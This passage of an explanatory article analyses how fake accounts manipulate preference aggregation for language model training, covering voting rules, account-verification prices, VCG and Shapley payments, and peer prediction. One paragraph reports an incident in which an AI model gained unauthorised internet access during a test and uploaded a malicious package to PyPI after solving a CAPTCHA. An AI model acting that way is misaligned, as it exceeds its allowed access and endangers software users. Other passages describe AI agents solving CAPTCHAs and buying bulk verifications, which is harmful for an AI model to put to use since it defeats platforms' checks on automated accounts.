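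Existing methods, including the MaxMin approach that trains for the worst-off group, are not strategy-proof. In the worst case, one dishonest rater can ruin a method that maximises average satisfaction. By exaggerating a preference about a feature that no other rater cares about, the dishonest rater pushes the model towards answers that nobody else likes.

Without further assumptions, any perfectly strategy-proof method can also do k times worse than the best possible model, where k is the number of raters. With 50 raters, it might deliver only 2% of the achievable satisfaction. The proof turns the training problem into an election. A strategy-proof method must behave either like a dictatorship or like a choice between two fixed options, and both can leave almost everyone dissatisfied.

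Kleine Buening and colleagues therefore settle for a method under which lying gains little. Their "Pessimistic Median of MLEs" has four steps:

1. Use each rater's comparisons to estimate how much weight that rater gives to each feature.
2. Work out a range of plausible weights around each estimate.
3. Take the median across raters, feature by feature, for every combination of plausible weights.
4. Choose the model that does best when judged by whichever of these medians is least favourable to it.

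They proved that, with probability at least 1 − δ, rater i gains no more than

$$C\,\kappa_i \sqrt{\frac{d + \log(k/\delta)}{n}}$$

by misreporting. C is a constant, and κ_i is larger when the rater's comparisons reveal less about the models that training could produce. Judging four times as many pairs halves the square root. The guarantee also requires that training can adjust the average level of each feature independently of the others, which may be unrealistic if, for example, more detailed answers are always longer.

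The median limits the effect of lying. Suppose five raters give conciseness the weights −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2, so the mean and the median are both 0. If the last rater reports 100 instead of 2, the mean jumps to 19.6, but the median stays at 0.

The last rater can also raise the median by telling the truth from several accounts. With two extra accounts, the weights are −2, −1, 0, 1, 2, 2 and 2, and the median rises to 1. With four extra accounts, it rises to 2, which is what this rater wants. Kleine Buening and colleagues don't model this attack. Their proofs assume a fixed set of k raters, but extra accounts increase k.

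A median is still harder to move than a mean when the crowd is large. Every two extra accounts shift it by one rater. Among 101 raters, ten extra accounts at the top of the range move the median from the 51st-lowest weight to the 56th. This will barely change the trained model if those raters have similar opinions, but if they are split into two opposed camps of nearly equal size, it can move the median from one camp to the other. The attacker must also supply separate comparisons for each account, but nothing in the method ensures that this extra work outweighs the benefit.

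The target rule could replace the median here. With α at zero, the reward model would ignore any feature that one rater likes and another dislikes. If everyone liked a feature, the model would use the smallest weight anyone gave it. If each rater wanted the weight to be as close as possible to the one they gave, extra accounts could no longer move it in their owner's favour. But with a thousand raters of varied tastes, the model might end up ignoring every feature.

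### Which assumptions the results depend on

All these theorems require that extra accounts *never* help, whatever the other raters do. Economists call this a dominant-strategy requirement. A developer might accept a weaker guarantee, such as that one extra account rarely makes a difference.

Majority rule can provide this weaker guarantee in a large crowd. Suppose 1,000 other raters are each equally likely to prefer A or B. A supporter of A who votes once gives A a 51% chance of winning. One extra account adds only 1.3 percentage points, but fifty raise A's chance to 95%. The guarantee is therefore useful against someone who votes twice, but not someone who can open accounts in bulk.

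Contested votes come down to a coin flip only because the rule must be neutral. If the developer gives up neutrality, the odds no longer have to be 50–50. The developer could keep the current model unless every rater wants to replace it, or keep it 90% of the time when raters disagree. The number of votes on each side still can't matter, so giving up neutrality allows a sensible default but doesn't restore majority rule.

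A default is more useful if the developer also assumes a limit on how many accounts are fake. *Sybil-Resilient Social Choice with Partial Participation* (2020) studies rules that add virtual votes for the status quo. Suppose 20 of 100 accounts are extra accounts and everyone votes. The developer adds 20 virtual votes for the current model, so a replacement needs more than half of 120 votes. Even if all 20 extra accounts support the replacement, it still needs votes from more than 40 of the 80 real raters. If the extra accounts all oppose it, 61 of the 80 real raters can still adopt it.

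As the share of extra accounts rises, the developer must add more virtual votes, which makes it harder for real raters to change the status quo. *Reality-Aware Social Choice* (2017) reports that such rules can guarantee real voters the power to change it only while fake voters make up less than a third of all voters. At one third, a replacement needs more than two thirds of the votes, and the real raters have exactly two thirds. These rules are not false-name-proof, because their protection holds only up to a certain number of extra accounts, which the developer has to estimate and an attacker can exceed.

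Wagman and Conitzer (2008) point out in *Optimal False-Name-Proof Voting Rules with Costly Voting* that the theorems also assume accounts are free. If opening another account costs more than a voter could gain from the extra vote, even majority rule becomes false-name-proof.

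## How much does it help if each extra account costs something?

Even a small cost per account can protect a large vote against people who have little to gain from winning it. It does much less against someone with thousands of dollars at stake, because passing a platform's phone check often costs less than a dollar. Higher costs would deter more attackers, but honest newcomers usually have to pay them too.

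### How much one more vote may add

Wagman and Conitzer worked out the best voting rule for cases where extra accounts cost something. In their model, raters choose between A and B, and each rater values a win for their favourite at 1. The first vote is free because everyone already has, say, an email address. Each further vote costs c, so c is the price of an extra account as a fraction of what winning is worth.

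Someone who has already voted for A will buy another vote only if it raises A's chance of winning by more than c. To be false-name-proof, the rule must therefore never let such a vote add more than c. If A and B are tied, neutrality gives A a 50% chance. One more vote for A can raise this to at most 1/2 + c, a second to at most 1/2 + 2c, and so on. The best rule takes each of these steps in full. If A has x_A votes, B has x_B, and A is not behind, A wins with probability

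$$P(A) = \min\{1,\ \tfrac{1}{2} + c\,(x_A - x_B)\}$$

This applies when both options have votes. If every vote is for one option, that option wins outright, as under the unanimity rule. Wagman and Conitzer proved that no other neutral, false-name-proof rule that satisfies participation gives the leading option a better chance.

With c = 0.15, A has a 65% chance of winning if it leads by 2 votes to 1, 80% at 3 to 1 and 95% at 4 to 1, and is certain to win at 5 to 1. If accounts were free, all four cases would be coin flips. When A leads 2 to 1, a supporter who buys another vote raises A's chance from 65% to 80%, which is worth exactly the 0.15 that the vote costs. If c is 1/2 or more, the formula becomes ordinary majority rule.

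The leader is certain to win once it is 1/(2c) votes ahead, however many people vote. Leads tend to grow with the number of voters, so a large vote nearly always produces a lead that big. Wagman and Conitzer proved that the chance of the rule agreeing with the majority approaches 100% as the number of voters grows, even if each voter is equally likely to prefer either option. In that case, with c = 0.1, the rule contradicts the majority about 9% of the time with 101 voters, 3% with 1,001 and 1% with 10,001.

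For three options, they found the best rule only under the narrower assumptions that each rater cares solely about their favourite and every option has at least one vote. That rule can behave oddly. With c = 0.3 and votes of 4, 2 and 1, the second option has no chance of winning, but one more vote for the third option gives the second a 3% chance. For four or more options, they could only calculate limits on how well a rule can do and suggest a way to search for good rules by computer.

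### When supporters share the bill

The results are much worse if supporters can pool their money. Suppose each extra vote costs c = 0.15 and the vote is tied at 2 to 2. If A's two supporters agree to buy one extra vote each, A's chance rises from 50% to 80%. Each of them gains 0.30 and pays 0.15.

If k supporters split the price of a vote, each pays only c/k. A rule that resists such groups must therefore let the next vote add no more than c/k when an option already has k votes. The best rule of this kind gives the leader a chance of

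$$P(A) = \min\left\{1,\ \tfrac{1}{2} + c\left(\frac{1}{x_B} + \frac{1}{x_B+1} + \dots + \frac{1}{x_A - 1}\right)\right\}$$

| Votes for A and B | Free accounts | c = 0.15, everyone pays alone | c = 0.15, supporters share costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 to 1 | 50% | 65% | 65% |
| 3 to 1 | 50% | 80% | 72.5% |
| 5 to 1 | 50% | 100% | 81% |
| 5 to 4 | 50% | 65% | 54% |

In a large crowd, the sum in brackets is close to the natural logarithm of x_A / x_B, so the result depends on the ratio of the votes, not the size of the lead. With c = 0.1, an option with twice as many votes as its rival has only a 57% chance of winning, and it would need about 148 times as many to be certain of it.

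Adding voters doesn't help, because it leaves the ratio roughly unchanged. Wagman and Conitzer proved that if c = 0.1 and each voter prefers A with a probability between one third and two thirds, the rule contradicts the majority at least 40% of the time in the limit of many voters. With c = 0.01, this rises to 49%, close to the 50% expected from a coin flip. The result assumes that supporters can hold each other to the agreement, which is easier in a small group of colleagues than among thousands of strangers.

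### Accounts that get cheaper in bulk

The first rule also assumes that even the hundredth extra account costs at least c. *Essays on Privacy, Information, and Anonymous Transactions* (Wagman, 2009) extends the rule to cases where each further account is cheaper than the last. The lead that guarantees a win then grows with the number of votes. The rule still comes to agree with the majority in large crowds if that lead grows sufficiently more slowly than the square root of the number of voters.

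Suppose an attacker's only cost is 0.3 for writing a program that can register any number of accounts. Wagman's formula then gives option A an 80% chance of winning if it leads by 100 votes to 1, but only 50% if it leads by 100 to 2. A one-off cost therefore gives almost no protection once each option has a second supporter.

### The price of a verified account

Many platforms check new users by sending a code to their phone. Sellers with thousands of SIM cards receive these codes for people who want more accounts. The University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms* describes an index that tracks the sellers' prices. Over the year to July 2025, one verification cost an average of $0.08 in Russia, $0.10 in the United Kingdom, $0.26 in the United States, $3.24 in Australia and $4.93 in Japan. The researchers attribute the high prices in Japan and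 Australia to the cost of SIM cards and rules requiring photo ID.

Prices also differ by platform. Worldwide, a verification cost an average of $0.08 for Meta, $0.10 for X, $0.12 for Amazon, $0.89 for Telegram and $1.02 for WhatsApp. When the researchers tried to verify US Facebook accounts, they succeeded 21% of the time with one large seller and over 90% with another, largely because platforms can recognise the virtual numbers that some sellers use. If a seller charged 26 cents even for failed attempts, a 21% success rate would raise the price of a working account to $1.24.

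Here, c is the price of an account divided by the value of winning. For someone who has bet $10,000 on a ranking, a 25-cent account gives c = 0.000025. The leader is then certain to win only with a lead of 20,000 votes, and a lead of 1,000 gives the leader a 52.5% chance of winning. If opinion splits 60 to 40, a lead of 20,000 takes 100,000 voters. For someone with only $1 at stake, c is 0.25 and a lead of two votes is enough.

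| Price of one verification | Lead needed, $1 stake | Lead needed, $100 stake | Lead needed, $10,000 stake |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0.08 (Meta, worldwide) | 7 | 625 | 62,500 |
| $0.26 (United States) | 2 | 193 | 19,231 |
| $1.02 (WhatsApp, worldwide) | 1 | 50 | 4,902 |
| $4.93 (Japan) | 1 | 11 | 1,015 |

The operator has to choose c without knowing what each rater stands to gain. Wagman and Conitzer's guarantee holds only if every rater's cost is at least c, so the operator must plan for the cheapest account and the largest stake. One person with a $10,000 bet forces the operator to use a rule that mostly ignores everybody else's votes. If the operator instead assumes $1 stakes, and 600 raters vote for A and 400 for B, the person with the bet can buy 202 accounts for $50.50 and make B certain to win.

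The model also gives each account one vote in one election, but a rater's account usually votes on many pairs of answers. If an account costs 25 cents and can vote on 20 pairs, each extra vote costs 1.25 cents. Majority rule is then safe only if nobody values winning a pair at more than 2.5 cents.

These prices are low compared with the other costs of an attack. At the US price, verifying the 157 accounts in Huang and colleagues' largest simulated attack on Arena would cost about $41, less than a tenth of the cost of their $440 classifier. Under a limit on interactions, the same attack would need 10,300 accounts, which would cost about $2,700 to verify.

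A phone check may not add much to the price of extra accounts on a small voting site. The Cambridge researchers found that one SIM card can serve hundreds of platforms. Sellers recover the card's cost on popular ones such as Facebook and profit on the rest. Laws may do more, since they affect every platform at once. After Russia banned registering accounts for other people, sellers suspended verifications with Russian numbers but still offered them with numbers from other countries.

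Sellers offer verifications for OpenAI and other platforms, according to the Cambridge Online Trust and Safety Index's *Methodology*. But OpenAI's *What does phone verification look like?* states that people no longer need a phone number to open an account or use ChatGPT. Developers still need one to create their first API key, a code that lets their software use OpenAI's models. Even then, one number can verify up to three accounts, according to OpenAI's *How many times can I use the same phone number*.

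### A cost that only limits the number of accounts

A cost can also be too low to stop people from opening extra accounts to get more of a shared reward. *The Cost of Sybils, Credible Commitments, and False-Name Proof Mechanisms* (Mazorra Roig and Della Penna, 2023) considers a reward of 10 split equally among accounts. Three other accounts have joined, and each account costs 0.1. A person with one account gets a quarter of the reward and keeps 2.4 after costs. With two accounts, they get two fifths and keep 3.8.

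In this example, an attacker profits most with 14 accounts, which collect 82% of the reward and leave 6.8 after costs. The cost does set a limit, because a fifteenth account would cost more than it added. To make even the second account unprofitable, each account would have to cost 1.5, or 15 times as much. An honest participant with one account would then spend 1.5 to receive 2.5.

### Whether puzzles still cost anything

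Wagman and Conitzer's example of a cost was the effort of solving a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to tell people from programs. If a program can solve the puzzle, another account costs only as much as running the program.

AI agents can now solve many of these puzzles, though not reliably. In *Open CaptchaWorld* (2025), a benchmark of web-based puzzles, people succeeded 93.3% of the time and every agent did far worse. *HLL* (Song, Su and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on ten kinds of puzzle. Claude Opus 4.6 solved 90% of the puzzles on uncluttered pages, including all the distorted-text ones, but only 56% of those that required clicking icons in the right order. GPT-5.4 solved 70% overall, and the weakest model solved 9%.

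Agents did worse when the page was cluttered or when the site also checked how they moved and clicked. But *Correct Answers, Closed Gates* (Song, Peng and colleagues, 2026) found that by October, GPT-5.5 was passing 67% to 80% of puzzles with such behaviour checks when it ran in the better agent software.

Designers can still make puzzles that are harder for software. In *Next-Gen CAPTCHAs* (2026), people passed 98.8% of the time, and the tested agents failed most attempts. But an attacker doesn't need a high success rate if attempts are cheap and unlimited. An agent that passes 80% of the time needs 1.25 attempts per account on average, and one that passes 5% of the time needs 20. If each attempt cost one cent, even the weaker agent would spend an average of only 20 cents per account. A site therefore has to limit failed attempts or make each one expensive.

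In one incident at Anthropic, a CAPTCHA made an AI model spend a lot of computing time registering a single account, but did not keep it out. During a test of its hacking abilities, the company's Mythos 5 model gained unauthorised access to the internet and tried to publish a malicious package on PyPI, a public library of Python software, which required an account. Hundreds of pages of the 1,022-page transcript deal with the sign-up CAPTCHA, according to Сизов (2026), in *Anthropic виявляє, що шахрайські агенти ШІ ненавидять CAPTCHA*, a Ukrainian version of a TechCrunch report. The model took so long over one image puzzle that the puzzle expired, according to a description quoted by Schneier (2026), in *Are AIs Still Struggling with CAPTCHAs?*. It eventually uploaded the package, according to Slashdot's *Anthropic Reveals Rogue AI Agents Hate CAPTCHAs* (2026).

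Puzzles also take honest people's time and patience. Schneier on Security's *Bots Are Better than Humans at Solving CAPTCHAs* quotes a study in which 1,400 people solved 14,000 puzzles. The puzzles that took longest were not always the ones people disliked most, so an operator can't judge the burden on honest users from solving times alone.

### Fees, deposits, waiting periods and work

In Wagman and Conitzer's model, an honest rater pays nothing because the first account is free. A phone check is nearly free for people who already have a number. An operator that charges for accounts can't easily make each person's first one free, because it doesn't know which accounts are somebody's first.

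Charging for the first account also prevents any rule from satisfying participation, as Wagman proved. For example, a rater whose favourite is already certain to win would do better to stay away and save the money.

One way to compare the measures is by how strict each would have to be to deter the same attack. If an attacker needs 150 accounts and stands to gain $10,000, each account must cost the attacker about $67. The figures below are illustrative and assume that deposits last three months, money could otherwise earn 5% a year, and an honest newcomer's time is worth $15 an hour.

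| Measure | Requirement per account | Cost to an honest newcomer |
|---|---|---|
| Fee | $67 | $67 |
| Refundable deposit, no extra accounts caught | $5,333 | $67 in lost interest |
| Refundable deposit, half of extra accounts caught | $130 | About $3 on average |
| Unpaid work, attacker's time worth $15 an hour | 4.4 hours | 4.4 hours, worth $67 |
| Unpaid work, attacker pays helpers $3 an hour | 22 hours | 22 hours, worth $333 |
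| Waiting period | No length is enough by itself | No vote until the wait ends |

A fee costs a newcomer as much per account as it costs an attacker. A deposit is better only if the operator can catch extra accounts and keep their deposits. The $3 average in the table includes a 1% risk that the operator wrongly keeps an honest person's deposit. It doesn't reflect the difficulty for people who can't spare $130 for three months. Raters also have to trust an operator that makes money whenever it accuses someone of cheating.

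Work requirements favour whoever has the cheapest labour. If the attacker can hire people for a fifth of what a newcomer's time is worth, each account costs the newcomer five times as much as it costs the attacker. If an AI agent can do the work for a few cents, no reasonable amount of it will deter the attacker. An advantage of work over a waiting period is that the operator may be able to use the results.

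Waiting periods do little to discourage extra accounts because 150 accounts can wait at the same time. A 30-day wait delays the attacker by 30 days whether they have one account or 150, just as a registration program has to be written only once. An attacker in a hurry can buy older accounts. These sell for more than new ones, according to Surfshark (2026), a company that sells privacy software, so a wait adds something to the price. But it also denies a vote to honest visitors who come only once.

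All the amounts of money and work in the table are proportional to what the attacker stands to gain. To deter someone who stands to gain $100, the operator would need a fee of only 67 cents, or a deposit of $1.30 if it catches half of the extra accounts.

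## What changes when groups pay for influence or sell their data?

A phone check costs the same whatever the account's owner later reports. Some proposals for language models instead charge groups for influence, and the charge rises with the harm a group's report does to others. These charges can ensure that a group with one account gains nothing by lying, but a group with two accounts can sometimes get the outcome it wants without paying. Developers who buy data face a related problem, because the best-known formula for dividing the money among sellers pays a seller more for offering the same dataset twice.

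### Paying for the loss to others

The Vickrey–Clarke–Groves (VCG) mechanism asks all participants how much money each possible outcome is worth to them. It chooses the outcome with the highest total reported value, then charges each participant the loss that their presence imposes on the others. If v_j(x) is the value that participant j reports for outcome x, and x* is the chosen outcome, participant i pays

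$$p_i = \max_x \sum_{j \neq i} v_j(x) - \sum_{j \neq i} v_j(x^*)$$

The first term is the most value the others could have had without i, and the second is the value they actually get. If two people bid $100 and $80 for a painting, the higher bidder wins and pays $80, because the other bidder loses that much by not getting the painting.

VCG is strategy-proof. A participant's payoff after payment is their own value for the outcome plus the others' reported value, minus an amount they can't affect. If they report truthfully, the mechanism chooses the outcome that maximises this sum, so lying can't increase their payoff.

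Conitzer and Yokoo give an example of how extra accounts can change the result of a combinatorial auction, which sells several items at once and accepts bids on bundles. Bob offers $100 for items A and B together. Alice values the pair at $80, and neither has any use for one item alone. If Alice bids truthfully, Bob wins.

Suppose Alice instead bids $80 for A from one account and $80 for B from another. Her accounts win because their bids total $160. Without the first account, Bob would get both items, for a value of $100. With it, the value going to the other bidders is only the second account's $80 bid for B. The first account therefore pays the $20 difference, and the second pays $20 by the same calculation. Alice gets both items for $40, although Bob values them more.

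VCG in effect gives each account a discount on its bid equal to the amount by which the account raises the total value. If Alice had used one account to bid $160 for the pair, she would have raised the total from $100 to $160, received a $60 discount and paid $100. With two accounts, she gets the $60 discount twice. If each account had bid $100, she would have paid nothing.

A bidder who would win anyway can use the same trick to save money. In an example from *False-name-Proof Combinatorial Auction Mechanisms* (Yokoo, 2010), a bidder values one item at $6, another at $5 and the pair at $11, while a rival offers $8 for the pair. The bidder pays $8 with one account but only $5 ($3 + $2) with two.

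An attacker can also abandon an account after the auction. Conitzer and Yokoo describe a bidder who wants only item B and uses a second account to place a high bid on item A. The second bid reduces the price of B to zero, so the bidder gets B for free and never pays for A. The usual definition of false-name-proofness doesn't cover this case, but most false-name-proof auctions resist it.

### A decision that everyone shares

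When the outcome is shared, the attacker doesn't need bundles. Suppose a developer will deploy one of two fine-tuned models, X or Y. X is worth $10 to Alice, and Y is worth $100 to Bob. If both report these values truthfully, the developer deploys Y. Alice could get X deployed by claiming it is worth $101 to her, but she would then have to pay $100 to cover Bob's loss.

If Alice reports $101 from each of two accounts, X wins by $202 to $100. With only one of these accounts, X would still win by $101 to $100. Removing either account wouldn't change the result, so VCG charges both nothing. Alice gains $10, Bob loses $100 and the developer collects no money.

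Alice has to guess how strong the opposition is. If Bob reported $150, her two accounts would still win, but neither could win alone, so each would pay $49. A third account reporting $101 would bring the total charge back to zero. If Bob also opens extra accounts, the result depends on who enters the larger numbers.

A better payment rule can't fix this without a trade-off. *Coexistence of Utilitarian Efficiency and False-name-proofness in Social Choice* (Lesca, Todo and Yokoo, 2014) proves that no mechanism can always pick the outcome with the highest total value, be false-name-proof and satisfy participation. The proof assumes that every account could have the same range of preferences, and that at least two outcomes could be somebody's clear favourite. Nearly all real decisions meet these conditions.

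Lesca and colleagues then looked at what is possible without participation. One of their mechanisms adds to each account's VCG payment a surcharge equal to the largest gap that any other account reports between its best and worst outcomes. Each of Alice's two false accounts would then pay $101 because of the other's report, so she would spend $202 to gain $10.

But an honest Alice with one account would pay a $100 surcharge because of Bob's report, even though her model lost. She would rather not take part, so the mechanism suits only groups whose members have to, such as the developers of a shared piece of software.

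### What a safe auction costs

Yokoo, Sakurai and Matsubara (2002), in *The Effect of False-name Bids in Combinatorial Auctions*, similarly proved that no false-name-proof combinatorial auction always gives the items to the bidders who value them most if bidders must never lose by taking part. The proof compares three situations in which a rival offers $12 for a pair of items and nothing for either one alone.

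1. One bidder values item A at $10, and another values item B at $10. Each should win one item. Someone who valued A at only $2.01 should also win it, and can't be charged more than $2.01. The auction can't charge more for a bid of $10 either, or the bidder would bid $2.01 instead. The same applies to B.
2. One bidder values each item at $10 and the pair at $20, and should win both. With two accounts, this bidder could recreate the first situation and pay at most $4.02. To make the second account useless, the auction must charge no more than this for one account.
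3. One bidder values each item at $5 and the pair at $10, so the rival should win. But this bidder can pretend to be the one in the second situation and get the pair for at most $4.02. Lying therefore pays.

VCG is safe if the items satisfy a condition called submodularity, which means roughly that an item adds less value the more items there already are. Let V(S) be the highest total value that a given group of bidders can get from a set of items S. The condition is that, for every group of bidders and any two sets S and T,

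$$V(S) + V(T) \ge V(S \cup T) + V(S \cap T)$$

Bob's bid in the first auction violates the condition, since A and B are each worth nothing to him alone but $100 together. When the condition holds, the presence of one account never increases what another adds to the total, so splitting a bid can't increase the discount. For example, it holds in an auction of identical hours of computing time if each additional hour is worth no more to a bidder than the one before. Both the bids and the bidders' true values must satisfy the condition.

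Sellers often choose combinatorial auctions because some items are worth more together. They could instead use a false-name-proof auction, such as one that sells all the items as a single bundle to the highest bidder. But if ten bidders each want a different item worth $10, selling the bundle achieves only $10 of a possible $100 in value. Under a mild assumption, every false-name-proof auction of m items achieves, in the worst case, at most 2/(m + 1) of the best possible value, which is 18% for ten items.

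Alkalay-Houlihan and Vetta (2014), in *False-Name Bidding and Economic Efficiency in Combinatorial Auctions*, argue that a seller may do better to keep VCG and tolerate some false names. They use a number, α, to measure how strongly items complement each other. For example, α is 7 if a broadcasting licence is worth $1 billion to a company with no other licence and adds $7 billion for a company that already has one. They prove that when no bidder can gain by changing their own bids, VCG achieves at least 1/(1 + α) of the best possible total value, even with false names.

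This guarantees half of the best value when α is 1, but only an eighth when α is 7. It also requires either that only one bidder uses false names, or that bidders never risk paying more than their items are worth and α limits their bids as well as their true values. For Alice and Bob's items, which are worthless separately, α is infinite, so there is no guarantee, although the actual loss is only 20%. The theorem also doesn't apply to shared decisions. Alice's two accounts replaced a model worth $100 with one worth $10, and the loss would have been larger if she had cared less about the choice.

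### Charging groups for influence on a language model

*Mechanism Design for LLM Fine-tuning with Multiple Reward Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) applies a version of VCG to a platform that trains one model for several groups, such as the departments of a company or the hospitals in a city. Each group reports a reward model and its number of members. The platform trains the model to maximise the members' total satisfaction, minus a penalty for moving too far from the original model. Each group pays for the loss it causes the others, including any change in the penalty.

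Sun and colleagues tested this with Llama-2 7B and two simulated groups, one that wanted harmless answers and one that wanted humorous ones. A group got a model it liked better by overstating its size or exaggerating how its tastes differed from the other group's. But its payment rose by more than the benefit, so each group did best by reporting truthfully.

This protects against a group of 10 that claims to have 200 members, but not against a group that registers twice. The paper's model has a fixed number of groups, each with one report, and the main analysis doesn't cover false names.

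The published formula shows how much a second registration could matter. Suppose a model answers half the time in style X and half in style Y. One group has 100 members who want Y, and another has 10 who want X. Each member values their preferred style at 1 and the other at 0. The penalty is ten times the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much the model has changed.

| What the group of 10 reports | Style used almost always | Its total payment |
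|---|---|---|
| One group of 10 | Y | Almost 0 |
| One group of 200 | X | About 100 |
| Two groups of 200 | X | Less than 0.001 |

Style X is worth only 10 to the small group, so the group wouldn't pay 100 for it. But the group gets the same result almost free by registering twice.

The options for repairing the payments are limited. Sun and colleagues proved that, for several common penalties, any other strategy-proof payment for the same training rule differs from theirs only by an amount that doesn't depend on the group's own report. Lesca and colleagues' surcharge is such an amount, and it drives honest participants away.

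Checking identities may be easier here than on a public voting site, because a platform that sends invoices to twenty hospitals can find out who they are. It would still have to decide whether three departments of one hospital count as one group or three. False groups also add computation, since calculating the exact payments takes one additional training run per group.

Other proposals sell influence over individual answers. In *Mechanism Design for Large Language Models* (2023), advertisers compete to influence each successive token, which is a word or piece of a word. *Truthful Aggregation of LLMs with an Application to Online Advertising* (2024) adds up the advertisers' reported rewards and makes replies with a higher total more likely. An advertiser that submits the same report from two accounts therefore counts twice. Whether this is profitable depends on the payments, and the paper's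 strategy-proofness guarantee doesn't settle the question because it assumes one report per advertiser.

*Token-Level Advertising* (2026) also offers a form of strategy-proofness for a single-winner auction. In an ordinary second-price auction for one item, extra bids are useless because they can only raise the winner's price. In this auction, however, advertisers' reports influence the text as well as who wins, so an advertiser with two accounts might be able to use one to steer the text in favour of the other. The auction therefore needs its own proof that false names don't help.

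### Why a copied dataset earns more

A developer who buys data from several people may want to pay each of them according to how much their data improved the model. The Shapley value, a formula from cooperative game theory, calculates these payments by considering every order in which the sellers' data could be added. Each seller receives the average amount by which adding their data raises the model's value.

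*A Marketplace for Data* (2018) shows how a seller can exploit this formula by copying data. Suppose Alice and Bob have identical datasets, and either one makes a model worth $60. Whoever arrives first adds $60 and the other adds nothing, so each earns $30 on average. If Alice offers her dataset again from a second account, one of her accounts arrives first two times in three. She now earns $40 and Bob earns $20, although the model hasn't improved. With ten accounts, Alice would earn about $54.50.

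Sellers' datasets don't have to be identical for copying to be profitable. Han, Wooldridge and colleagues (2020), in *Replication Robust Payoff Allocation in Submodular Cooperative Games*, proved that copying never reduces a seller's total Shapley payment if data have diminishing returns and copies add no value. In their example with three sellers, one seller's data add 3 if they arrive first, 2 on average if they arrive second, and 1 if they arrive last. Each position is equally likely, so the seller earns 2. If the seller adds a copy, the chance that at least one version arrives before both other sellers' data rises from a third to a half, and the seller's total payment rises to 7/3. Diminishing returns make copying profitable here, even though they protect VCG from false names.

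If data are valuable only in combination, a seller can gain by splitting a dataset across accounts, without copying anything. *Quotient Semivalues for False-Name-Resistant Data Attribution* (Burnat and Davidson, 2026) gives an example in which two sellers' datasets are worthless apart and worth 1 together, so each seller is paid a Shapley value of 1/2. If one seller divides their data between two accounts and both parts are essential, each of the three accounts earns 1/3, so that seller gets 2/3. Therefore, no payment rule can give every account its exact Shapley value and also be false-name-proof.

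### What copy-resistant payments give up

One alternative is to pay each account the amount by which the model's value would fall without its data. This "leave-one-out" rule pays nothing for copies, but it also pays nothing to Alice and Bob when they honestly offer the same data. Someone who obtained Bob's dataset could reduce his payment to zero by uploading a copy.

The Banzhaf value averages an account's contribution over every possible set of other accounts, giving each set equal weight. Han and colleagues proved that, under the same conditions, one copy leaves a seller's total unchanged and further copies reduce it. But the payments may no longer add up to the model's value, and a copy can still hurt other sellers. If the developer rescales the payments to total $60, copying becomes profitable again.

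*A Marketplace for Data* proposes reducing the Shapley payment for data that resemble someone else's, according to *Collaborative Machine Learning Markets with Data-Replication-Robust Payments* (2019). Burnat and Davidson instead group similar data into clusters, pay each cluster as if it were one seller, and divide the payment within it.

The table applies these rules to Alice and Bob's identical datasets. The illustrative reduction for similarity halves an account's payment for every identical dataset in another account.

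| Payment rule | Each seller before copying | Alice after one copy | Bob after Alice's copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley | $30 | $40 | $20 |
| Leave-one-out | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| Banzhaf | $30 | $30 | $15 |
| Banzhaf, rescaled to total $60 | $30 | $40 | $20 |
| Shapley, reduced for similarity | $15 | $10 | $5 |
| One cluster, divided equally among accounts | $30 | $40 | $20 |
| One cluster, divided equally among known owners | $30 | $30 | $30 |

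Only the last rule pays out the full $60 and protects both sellers, but it requires the developer to know who owns each account.

In tests with simulated sellers, Burnat and Davidson found that clustering kept sellers from profiting by copying data, but not by splitting it. Under the Shapley value, a seller who duplicated data across several accounts earned 1.74 times the honest payment, and clustering reduced this to 0.96 times. A seller who divided different examples among three accounts earned about 1.6 times the honest payment with or without clustering, because there were no copies to find.

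Clustering can also help an attacker by grouping honest sellers with them. If the sellers in a cluster share its payment equally by account, an attacker with several accounts takes part of the honest sellers' money. When 40% of the links between unrelated data were false, the attacker earned 2.46 times the honest payment, more than without clustering.

Preference data are especially hard to cluster. Two honest raters who agree on the same pair of answers submit identical comparisons, so a similarity test could mistake them for copies. A rater who splits work across three accounts may judge different pairs on each, so the test would have no shared comparisons to match.

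A flat price per comparison removes the gain from this kind of splitting. In Burnat and Davidson's tests, a flat rate per example left the splitter's pay unchanged, but a seller who duplicated data earned 1.77 times the honest amount. A developer who chooses which pairs raters see can prevent some duplication by sending each pair out only once, but then loses the repeated judgements that help catch mistakes.

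## What goes wrong when raters are paid for agreeing with each other?

When a platform pays a flat price per comparison, a random click earns as much as a careful judgement. To reward care, the platform can pay raters more when their answers match other people's. But someone with two accounts can submit matching answers from both, and the formulas that researchers designed to stop raters from matching without doing the work don't prevent this.

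### Why platforms pay for agreement

There is no answer key for which of two chatbot replies is better, and checking every judgement would take as much work as making it. *Crowdsourced Judgement Elicitation with Endogenous Proficiency* (Dasgupta and Ghosh, 2013) points out that the platform's only evidence about a task is then what other raters said about it. Peer prediction pays raters based on how their reports relate to those other reports.

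In the simplest version, called output agreement, two raters judge the same pair and each earns a point if their answers match. *Mechanisms for Making Crowds Truthful* (Jurca and Faltings, 2009) describes two early uses. On Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, customers could pay a worker only if a second worker gave the same answer. The ESP Game showed two strangers the same image and gave them points when they typed the same label. Players could beat the game by agreeing to type "a" or "the" for every picture. Even honest players had little reason to be specific, because matching on "painting" earned as many points as matching on "Picasso".

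Suppose the better reply appears on the left half the time, and honest raters pick it 80% of the time, making their mistakes independently. Two honest raters are both right or both wrong with probability 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68, so each earns an average of 0.68 points per task. If all raters always pick the left reply, each earns a full point per task, but the platform learns nothing about which reply is better.

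More elaborate formulas can have the same weakness. The original peer prediction mechanism, from 2005, uses known probabilities to calculate how well each report predicts another rater's. In an equilibrium, nobody can gain by changing only their own behaviour. Kong and Schoenebeck (2016), in *Equilibrium Selection in Information Elicitation without Verification via Information Monotonicity*, note that the mechanism has dishonest equilibria as well as an honest one, and that the dishonest ones often pay more.

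### Subtracting the agreement that chance would produce

Dasgupta and Ghosh fixed this by using several tasks. Suppose Ana and Ben both judge pair 1. Ana also judges pair 2, which Ben never sees, and Ben judges pair 3, which Ana never sees. The platform calculates Ana's pay for pair 1 as follows:

1. It adds one point if Ana and Ben gave the same answer on pair 1.
2. It subtracts one point if Ana's answer on pair 2 matches Ben's answer on pair 3, for example because both chose "left".

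Another version uses averages over many other tasks in the second step. In either version, the platform can add a constant so that nobody's pay is negative, then scale the result up enough to make careful work worthwhile.

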